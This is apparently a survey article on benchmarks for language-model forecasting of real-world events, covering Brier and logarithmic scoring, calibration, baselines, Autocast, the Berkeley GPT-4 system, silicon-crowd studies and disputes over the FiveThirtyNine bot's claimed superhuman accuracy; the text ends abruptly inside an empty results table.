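# Benchmarks for language-model forecasting of world events

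## How forecasts are scored and what they are compared with

Forecasting benchmarks for language models test how well the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude predict real events, such as the winner of an election, next quarter's economic growth or the date of a product launch. The model receives a question about the future and returns a probability, which the testers score once the outcome is known. Autocast, an early benchmark from 2022, consisted of questions from human forecasting competitions. Since then, researchers have built tests in which models search the web, trade on prediction markets or revise their forecasts over months. One reason for this work is that governments and companies rely on forecasts, and human forecasters are slow and expensive.

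*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statistical from judgmental forecasting. Statistical forecasting extends a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, and does best when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. In judgmental forecasting, a person uses history, knowledge of the field, rough estimates and the news to assign a probability to an event that may have few precedents. Most benchmarks for language models test judgmental forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds as the problem of predicting something unobserved from what was available before a given moment, but numerical forecasts are compared with those of statistical models, and event forecasts with those of people and markets. Any numerical question can also be turned into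 an event question by asking whether the number will pass a set threshold.

### What a question consists of

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced a benchmark called FABench. One of its questions is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The forecast date is 1 July 2026, and the question resolves on 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics publishes the release that the resolution rule names as the source. The rule needs to specify the first estimate because statistical offices revise their figures. Although the quarter had ended by 1 July, predicting the estimate was still a forecast because nobody outside the statistical office could look it up.

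The rule for settling a question can matter more than its headline wording. Halawi and colleagues print a question from April 2023 on whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would achieve liftoff before 1 May. Under its rule, the answer was Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power by the deadline. Starship did so on 20 April, so the answer was Yes even though the rocket blew up about four minutes later. Even careful rules leave some disputes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways.

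### The Brier score

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to grade probabilities. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction, though they express very different confidence. Most benchmarks therefore use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wrote that the scoring schemes of the day gave forecasters an incentive for "playing the system", because they could do better by studying the scheme than the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to forecast anything except what they believed.

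For a yes-or-no question, the score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Testers average it over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third happen. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, because the confident miss on the third event outweighs the two sensible forecasts.

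Brier's aim of rewarding honesty follows from a line of algebra. If the event has a true probability p, the score that a forecast f can expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when f = p. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90% scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

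Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. Some plausible scores lack the property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an honest forecast for that 70% event would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to claim 100%.

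Squared probabilities are hard to read, and in 2026 Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always answers 50% gets 50, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 0. The three forecasts above score 44. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores 51, so the index is not a percentage of correct answers. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question the index reduces to the plain distance and has the flaw just described. This has little effect in practice. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to honest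 forecasting, and if testers take the square root only after averaging over all questions, the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty, and a forecast of 0% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. The benchmark *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) caps the loss by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Among the large forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The choice of score can change which forecaster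 ranks first. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one model trained on different rules. On 965 new questions, the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score.

These guarantees concern the expected score, so they do not apply to a forecaster who cares only about finishing first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 that has to forecast US politics in 2025. An honest system averages over both possible winners of the presidential election. A gambling system assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly, so it does badly half the time and otherwise beats every honest system. The winner of one human contest admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning". Nobody has shown that language models gamble like this on purpose,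 but a model can benefit in the same way without intending to. When testers compare many models on questions that depend on the same few events, the top score probably partly reflects luck. Testing over several separate periods is the obvious remedy.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure this, testers sort the forecasts by probability into bins, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A value of 0.05 means the stated probabilities were off by five percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Wang and colleagues use bins of equal width, while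 *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on training models to search, uses bins with equal numbers of forecasts.

A model can have a good Brier score without good calibration, or the reverse, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also warns. On FABench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within one Brier Index point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but its calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference might not matter to a user who only wants to know which of two events is more likely, but it should matter to someone deciding whether a probability is high enough to justify acting on it.

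Scoring forecasters on calibration alone can favour a less-informed one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred does become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites becomes pope and the forecast implied one in ten.

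The Brier score gets this case right, and splitting it into parts shows why. If one groups together all forecasts that state the same probability, then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Discrimination is the spread of the groups' frequencies around b, the overall share of Yes answers, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). The forecaster who says 1% throughout scores 0 − 0 + 0.0099 = 0.0099, and the informed one scores 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 = 0.0085. The informed forecaster's score is lower, and so better, because its discrimination is almost four times its calibration error.

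### Why a score needs a reference point

The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not the forecaster. Teaching slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, therefore advise against comparing Brier scores from different samples. The distortion can be large. Wang and colleagues report two sets of questions from March 2026, in which 22% and 63% of the answers were Yes. A forecaster who knew only the percentage for each set, and gave it as the forecast for every question, would have a Brier Index of 58.4 on the first set and 51.7 on the second.

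Averaging scores over mixed questions can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but improves moderately on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. Someone who cares mainly about rare disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

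A comparison therefore means little unless the forecasters answered the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares each pair of models only on questions both answered, and estimates the uncertainty of the difference by repeatedly resampling the questions. Refusals complicate such comparisons. Wang and colleagues score each model on the questions it answered, although two OpenAI models declined some political ones. *Do Your Own Research* gives every refusal a score of 0.25, as if the model had forecast 50%. Some benchmarks build the comparison into the score. ForecastBench adjusts its Brier Index for question difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Metaculus uses peer scores, which measure a forecaster against the others on the same question. Open-ended questions, where the forecaster has to think of the possible answers, need different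 scoring methods.

The easiest baseline to beat is a constant forecast of 50%, but on about a quarter of the FABench questions the models did worse than that on average, with or without access to documents. A constant forecast equal to the event's usual frequency is harder to beat. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts did better, at about 0.095.

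A crowd forecast combines the predictions of many people on a site such as Metaculus, often by taking the median. Individual errors partly cancel, so the crowd is more accurate than most of its members and harder for a model to match than a typical human forecaster. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users beat combinations of only the best five, ten or thirty.

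Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community in 2011. Five research teams competed on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and the Good Judgment Project won. Each year it picked the top 2% of its volunteers and put them into elite teams. Their accuracy held for two years in a row, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, although some experts had expected it to fall back towards the average, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments*. How much of this was talent is less clear, since the superforecasters also had a flattering label and able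 teammates. Scores from those years need to be halved before they are compared with current ones, because the project used Brier's original scale, which counts the error on Yes and the error on No separately and runs from 0 to 2 (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

The fourth common point of comparison is the market price. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 63 cents is read as a probability of 63%. The price changes with the news, so a fair comparison uses the price at the time of the model's forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* uses that price and subtracts the market's logarithmic score from the model's on the same question. A positive result means the model gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market did.

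Comparing a model with human forecasters isn't meaningful if the model can look up their forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, every model with access to the market price, from a small untrained one to Claude Opus 4.5, converged on that price, and none reliably beat it. One solution is to hide the price, but Paleka and colleagues suggest showing the model the human forecast and measuring how much the model adds to it.

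### Models, agents and the choice of when to test

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers publish these dates as a guide for users, but the dates are less reliable than they look. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answers that it has no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues used a prompt that gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed such a visit in October. The release date is a safer limit, at least for a model whose weights and instructions do not change afterwards.

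A model usually needs retrieval to forecast later events well. In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it makes a forecast. Researchers fixed the steps in advance in early systems, whereas a forecasting agent chooses what to search for, what to read and when to stop. Xu and colleagues treat this difference as a matter of degree, ranging from a single prompt and answer to long research on the open web. The program around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sometimes averages several forecasts. A benchmark score measures the model and its scaffold together, so a better search tool can raise the score even if the model stays the same.

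All of these systems require a choice about when to ask the questions. A live benchmark uses questions that are still open, so the outcome cannot leak to the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. However, results can take months, by which point newer models may have replaced the ones being tested, and the newer models are then tested on different questions. Live testing also doesn't prevent models from copying human forecasts.

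In a backtest, testers pose questions that have already resolved as if it were an earlier date. Scores are available immediately, and any number of models can answer the same questions. The danger is leakage, mainly because the model may have learned the outcome in training or retrieval may bring up a page with later information. Restricting a search engine to old pages helps only partly, because sites update articles without changing the date on them. A backtest also becomes less useful as newer models are trained. All 287 questions in FABench's first release have a forecast date of 1 July 2026, so the score of a model trained on text from later that summer would not measure forecasting.

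## Autocast and the Berkeley system: forecasting from retrieved news, 2022 to 2024

For *ForecastQA* (2020), Jin, Khanna and colleagues paid online workers to write 10,392 questions from 2019 news articles, and let models read only articles published before a set date. The best model answered 60.1% of the test questions correctly, while a group of graduate students who could search Google under the same date limit answered 79.4% correctly.

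### Autocast

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found many of these questions ambiguous or meaningless, such as how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to by September 2019. The graduate students had also answered after the events, so they are a doubtful stand-in for real forecasters. For Autocast, Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Experienced forecasters write the questions there, and the sites record how the crowd forecast changes while each question is open.

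Autocast has three types of question. One true-or-false question asks whether a Tesla car would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021 (it did not). One multiple-choice question asks how many US Supreme Court vacancies would arise in 2021, with options from none to three or more (the answer was none). Numerical questions ask for a quantity or a date, such as the day the US-Canada border would reopen (8 November 2021). Almost half of the 6,707 questions were still open in 2022, and Zou and colleagues left those out of the test.

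The remaining questions formed a backtest, which Zou and colleagues split at 11 May 2021 to guard against leakage. They trained models on questions that had closed or resolved by then and tested them on 907 later ones. The underlying language models also dated from before the test period. To supply news, they collected more than 200 gigabytes of articles from 2016 to mid-2022 and sorted them by publication date, so that a program could give the model only what a forecaster could have read at the time.

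The program found articles mainly by matching words. It used BM25, a standard formula that ranks articles by how often they contain the question's words, with more weight on rare words. A neural network then reordered the top results. T5, a Google language model with at most 2.8 billion parameters (very small by today's standards), read the ten best articles. It cut each to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), encoded each together with the question, and produced an answer from all ten at once without writing out any reasoning. Zou and colleagues had fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on the older questions.

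They also built a version that read one article for each day a question was open and updated its forecast daily. They trained it to predict, for each day, the average of that day's crowd forecast and the final outcome. They included the crowd forecasts so that the model could learn from daily revisions how much a piece of news should change a forecast, which it could not learn from the outcome alone.

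| Forecaster | True/false, % correct | Multiple choice, % correct | Numerical error, % of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 |
| T5 without articles | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
| T5 with ten articles | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| Version with one article a day | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 |
| Human crowd | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 |

Retrieved articles improved the forecasts, especially on multiple-choice questions, but the crowd's were much better on every question type. The daily version was no more accurate than the simpler ten-article version, but learning from the crowd improved its calibration. Its calibration error was 17%, compared with 40% for the ten-article version and 8% for the crowd.

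The crowd's 92.4% needs careful interpretation because it comes from the last crowd forecast before each question closed, when the outcome was often nearly settled. The models could also use news from those final days, but the ten-article version selected articles from the whole period the question was open and might have missed the decisive ones.

Progress on Autocast was slow. Halawi and colleagues report that no system in a competition with a large prize pool came near the human forecasters, and that better retrieval in *AutoCast++* (2023) raised the best accuracy only from 65.4% to 67.9%. *AutoCast++* deliberately left out the newer and stronger language models because their training data ran past mid-2021, so Autocast could no longer be used to test the models that people most wanted to test.

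### How the Berkeley system makes a forecast

In February 2024, Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a forecasting system built around GPT-4. The team included Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create Autocast. For a newer set of questions, they collected 48,754 questions and more than seven million individual forecasts from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER and the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold. After removing questions that were vague, purely personal or of little general interest, they kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions: 3,762 for training, 840 for validation (used to choose settings) and 914 for testing. Every test question opened in June 2023 or later, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models in the system, and all the others had resolved before June 2023. About two thirds of the test questions came from the two prediction markets.

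GPT-4 did poorly on these questions without news. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models this way, and most had Brier scores close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The best model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowd.

A test question about Kevin McCarthy illustrates what the system adds. In autumn 2023, just after he lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, a prediction market posted a question on whether he would resign from the House by 30 November. The system made its last forecast on the day of the deadline.

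The Berkeley system first has GPT-4 write search queries using two prompts. With one, GPT-4 writes queries directly from the question. With the other, it breaks the question into sub-questions and bases its queries on those. For an election, the first prompt leads to queries about polls, and the second to queries about campaign finance, the economy and foreign affairs. In trials, the two sets of queries retrieved equally relevant articles but had little in common, so Halawi and colleagues kept both prompts.

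The system sends the queries to NewsCatcher and Google News and takes up to ten English-language articles per query from each, all published between the day the question opened and the forecast date. This restriction depends on the services filtering dates correctly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues later found the date filters of Google Search and DuckDuckGo unreliable (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). In the McCarthy example, the search returned articles from 30 November itself.

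A search can return more than fifty articles, many of them irrelevant. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each one from 1 to 6 using its title and first 250 words, and the system discards those rated 3 or lower. Reading only the opening saves about 70% of the cost, but the filter is fairly rough. When Halawi and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's ratings of the full texts of 169 articles, it kept 73% of the articles GPT-4 rated as relevant, and GPT-4 rated about a third of the articles it kept as irrelevant.

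GPT-3.5 then condenses each remaining article to at most 100 words, with instructions to keep any detail that bears on the question. The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries. In McCarthy's case, some stated plainly that he had not announced anything.

The forecasting model works through a scratchpad, a prompt that lists steps for it to write out before it answers. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 versions on the validation questions. The best one tells the model to:

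1. restate the question in more detail;
2. give reasons why the answer might be No, and rate their strength;
3. do the same for Yes;
4. weigh the reasons and state a first probability;
5. check whether that probability is too confident or too cautious, and consider how often such events happen;
6. give a final probability.

Alongside this prompted model, the system uses an older GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned on successful forecasts. They ran the system on the training questions with two sets of articles, four scratchpads and two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. This produced 16 forecasts for each question and date, each with a written rationale, and they kept those that scored better than the crowd.

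Training a model on forecasts selected for beating the crowd can make it overconfident. If an event happened, every forecast that gave it a higher probability than the crowd did beats the crowd, however bad the reasoning. Halawi and colleagues therefore discarded forecasts that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points. For the rest, they trained the model to give the average of its own forecast and the crowd's. Of 73,632 rationales, 13,253 remained, and they trained on the 6,000 most recent because of budget limits. They call this method self-supervised, but it depends heavily on human forecasts, which are used both to select the rationales and to calculate the probabilities the model learns to give.

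The training examples left out the scratchpad instructions so that the model would learn which line of reasoning suits a question. The model drew up a decision tree without being told to when asked whether Israel would openly carry out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024.

The paper prints the fine-tuned model's answer on whether McCarthy would resign. The answer lists as strong reasons for No that he had expressed uncertainty about his future and that nothing in the articles pointed to an imminent resignation. Its reasons for Yes, rated moderate or weak, include hints from McCarthy that he wanted to leave. It describes a resignation as unlikely and gives a probability of 20%. The crowd's forecast was 1%, and McCarthy did not resign by the deadline.

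Halawi and colleagues attribute this caution to safety training, which may teach models to hedge. The written reasoning also suggests a simpler failure. It includes the possibility that McCarthy might not decide until after 30 November, but omits that the forecast was made on 30 November and that he had only hours left.

Finally, the system combines six forecasts: three from GPT-4 prompted with the three best scratchpads, and three from repeated runs of the fine-tuned model. It averages them, giving half the normal weight to the forecast furthest from the median. If five forecasts average 15% and the sixth is 60%, the plain average is 22.5% and the system's is about 19%. On the validation questions, combining forecasts improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.168 to 0.165.

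### How close the system came to the crowd

The system forecast each question on up to five dates, bunched towards the beginning, when forecasting sites are most active. For a question open for D days, the k-th forecast came (D − 1)^(k/5) days after the opening. For a 70-day window, roughly the average, the forecasts fell on days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Spacing the dates between the opening and the resolution would have leaked the answer, because a question on whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if it happens. A compressed schedule would therefore have hinted at Yes.

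Averaged over all dates and all 914 test questions, the results were as follows.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without news | 0.208 | 54.4 | – |
| Berkeley system | 0.179 | 57.7 | 71.5 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 61.4 | 77.0 |

The system closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the crowd. The remaining gap of 0.030 is about ten times the standard error that Halawi and colleagues report for each score. They warn that these standard errors are probably too small, because multiple forecasts on the same question are not independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap.

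Halawi and colleagues also compare their system's 71.5% accuracy with the 65.4% that Zou and colleagues reached on Autocast. They regard their questions as harder because the crowd got only 77% of them right, compared with more than 92% on Autocast. Some of that difference is probably because the Autocast figure uses the crowd's last forecast, while the Berkeley figure averages over forecasts that go back to a question's first days. This difference in timing also makes the two systems' accuracy hard to compare.

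The system came closest to the crowd on sports questions, scoring 0.175 against the crowd's 0.171, and did much worse on arts and recreation, with 0.221 against 0.146. Some categories are small, and Halawi and colleagues advise against reading much into their scores.

The Berkeley team removed parts of the system in turn to find out which mattered. Without the fine-tuned model, the Brier score rose from 0.179 to 0.186. Without the news articles as well, it rose to 0.206, almost exactly what GPT-4 had scored with a one-line answer and no scratchpad. Most of the improvement therefore came from the news, a smaller part from fine-tuning, and hardly any from the scratchpad on its own. Fine-tuning the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 worked nearly as well, giving a score of 0.181.

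Halawi and colleagues also write in the abstract that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". They looked for such settings on the validation questions and found three. The system did better when the crowd was unsure (a forecast between 30% and 70%), on the first three of the five dates, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. Its advantage was largest when the crowd was unsure, with a Brier score of 0.199 against the crowd's 0.246. They then applied the same conditions to the test questions.

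| Forecasts included | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

Most of the advantage disappeared on the test questions. Early dates and plentiful articles were not enough for the system to beat the crowd, and when the crowd was unsure, the two were nearly level. The system led clearly only on the 22% of forecasts where all three conditions held. Halawi and colleagues call this lead significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but researchers usually require about two.

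The lead is also less impressive than it sounds, because the condition excludes the crowd's confident forecasts, which are mostly correct. A well-calibrated forecaster who says between 30% and 70% can expect a Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25, so even a well-calibrated crowd would score poorly on these questions. The two scores, 0.240 and 0.247, are only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Someone who wanted to use the system this way would also need the crowd forecast first, to know when to use the system instead.

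A more practical use of the system is to combine its forecasts with the crowd's. An average that gave the crowd four times the weight of the system scored 0.146 on the full test set, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149. The system's forecasts therefore contained a little information that the crowd's lacked.

Halawi and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated but somewhat cautious, since it rarely gave probabilities below 5%, even when the crowd did so with good reason. They report calibration errors of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd, which look far too high for well-calibrated forecasts. These figures are close to the square roots of the two Brier scores, so they probably measure overall error instead.

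### Twelve models against a human crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler method in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a paper from the same month. Two of them had earlier entered GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament, where it did not do significantly better than assigning 50% to every question. They now tested whether many models together would do better, as human crowds do, without a retrieval system. The team included Philip Tetlock, who had led the Good Judgment Project.

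Schoenegger and colleagues ran a live test with 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held from October 2023 to January 2024, and they registered their main analyses in advance. The questions included whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year and whether NASA would re-establish communications with the Voyager 1 spacecraft. Within 48 hours of each question's opening, they put it to twelve models three times each, with the background and resolution rules from Metaculus. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open ones, and a few could search the web. The forecast of the "silicon crowd" was the median of all the answers.

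The median of the models had a Brier score of 0.20, and the median of the human forecasters had a score of 0.19. The models' score was significantly better than 0.25 (p = 0.026) but not significantly different from the human score (p = 0.85). The paper's title says the models "rival human crowd accuracy".

A p-value of 0.85 means that if the two crowds were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up 85% of the time. It does not mean that they are equally good. With only 31 questions and scores that vary widely between them, the test would have missed all but a very large difference. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the true difference from about 0.07 in the models' favour to about 0.09 in the humans' favour. That range includes both the 0.030 by which the Berkeley system trailed its crowd and the 0.059 by which GPT-4 trailed it without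 any news. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, even though only one reports a gap.

Schoenegger and colleagues recognized this problem and added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out a difference of more than 0.081, a margin they acknowledge is "quite wide". On these questions, the human crowd scored only 0.06 better than a constant forecast of 50%, so that uninformed forecast would also fall within the margin.

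By a rough calculation, a study would need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, if the scores varied as much as they did here. It could use fewer if it compared the two crowds question by question, which the published test did not do. Several of the 31 questions also concerned the same war in Gaza, so the set provides less information than 31 unrelated questions would. Later benchmarks such as ForecastBench, on which Tetlock and several of the Berkeley team worked together, included larger live tests.

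The human baseline was also weaker than it appears. The paper describes a crowd of 925 forecasters, but that figure counts everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, not the number who contributed to each median. Schoenegger and colleagues recorded the human median within about two days of a question's opening, to match the timing of the models. This was fair to both sides, but most of the crowd had not yet had time to read up on the question or react to news.

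The study does support the claim that the median forecast of many models, most of them mediocre, carries information about future events. The median beat nine of the twelve models. GPT-4 was one of the three that did better, and its score of 0.15 also beat the human crowd's, but with only 31 questions its lead over both could easily be luck. The models also shared a bias toward Yes, which taking the median cannot remove. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions, or 45%, resolved Yes.

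In a further experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median was slightly more accurate than letting the models revise, with scores of 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

A silicon crowd of newer models can still forecast poorly. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast Manifold questions without search. On the 94 questions that resolved after all of the models' training cutoffs, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.343, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. On a larger set, the market was about twice as accurate as the models, even when Douven used its price at each model's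 cutoff to exclude later news. This does not directly refute the result from Schoenegger and colleagues, because the questions were different and Douven's prompt left out the background that they had supplied. It does show that taking the median cannot make up for missing information. Douven got a better score, 0.241, by using older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, but that is only slightly better than a constant 50%.

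### What the early designs settled in advance

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* argued that both 2024 papers communicated their results without enough care and so gave the public an exaggerated idea of what the models could do. FutureSearch builds forecasting systems itself and declares this as a conflict of interest.

Autocast had included multiple-choice questions and questions about dates and quantities, but both 2024 studies used only yes-or-no questions. People on forecasting sites had already picked events worth asking about, set deadlines and written the background, so the models never had to generate possible events themselves. The Berkeley dataset split some multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no ones, but the system did not make the probabilities of the rival answers add up to 100%.

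The Berkeley system also made each forecast from scratch. When it returned to a question later, it ran a new search and had no record of its earlier forecast or the reasons for it. The daily version of Autocast's model, by contrast, carried information forward from one day to the next.

The pipeline also chose the evidence before the forecasting model ran, so if the summaries left something out, the model could not run another search or open the full article. One test question from July 2023 asked whether the film *Barbie* would gross at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend in the US. The system retrieved projections of a large lead for *Barbie*. The fine-tuned model treated them as reported results, wrote that the figures already exceeded the required ratio, and gave a probability of 95%. The crowd's forecast was 73% the day before the films opened, and the answer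 was No.

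## The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting and the problem of leaked answers

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, released a free forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine and described it as superhuman. The group's director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create Autocast. The election forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would need 15 or 20 years to reach that level. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) answered that their bot already performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters. They reasoned that the bot is superhuman because such crowds mostly are.

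### FiveThirtyNine and its backtest

FiveThirtyNine works much like the Berkeley system but has fewer parts and no fine-tuning. It prompts GPT-4o to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting. GPT-4o writes search queries, reads the news and opinion articles they return, and summarises the key facts. It then follows steps much like those of the Berkeley scratchpad, but also corrects for the news tending to be negative and sensational. FiveThirtyNine gave Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

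Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. They treated October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff and let the bot read only articles published before a set date. The bot was right on 87.7% of the questions (±1.4 points), and the Metaculus crowd was right on 87.0%.

A lead of 0.7 points on 177 questions amounts to about one question. The 1.4-point margin of error also looks too small, because an accuracy near 87% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes the technical report, which describes sampling five forecasts per question and averaging the results, so the margin probably reflects only how much the bot's answers varied from run to run.

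The Brier scores in the technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, are less favourable. The bot's own forecasts scored 0.100, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.095. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.093, only after Phan and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which adjusts each probability using a curve fitted to forecasts and outcomes. For example, raising the odds to the power 1.5 turns a forecast of 80% into 89%. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted in the same way.

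### The objections and the replies

Within days, readers were asking whether the bot had access to the answers. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI forecasting bots incoming* ran a Google search limited to pages from before October 2023. The search was based on one of the announcement's examples, a question on whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The top result was an article that Google dated to August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024, eleven days before the question's deadline. The article's hidden date tag was also from 2022, so the bot's code seemed likely to let the article through.

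The commenter later withdrew part of this objection. After a comment by AdamK, apparently the co-author Adam Khoja, the commenter looked more closely at the code and found that it checked for tags recording when a page was last updated. According to Paleka and colleagues, the bot also had a filter for articles that plainly contained later information. The commenter still doubted that the tags were reliable and offered to bet that the bot would do worse on questions about events that had not yet happened.

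Danny Halawi, who had led the Berkeley study, ran the bot's code on 324 new questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot did much worse than the crowd.

| Questions | FiveThirtyNine, Brier score | Crowd, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
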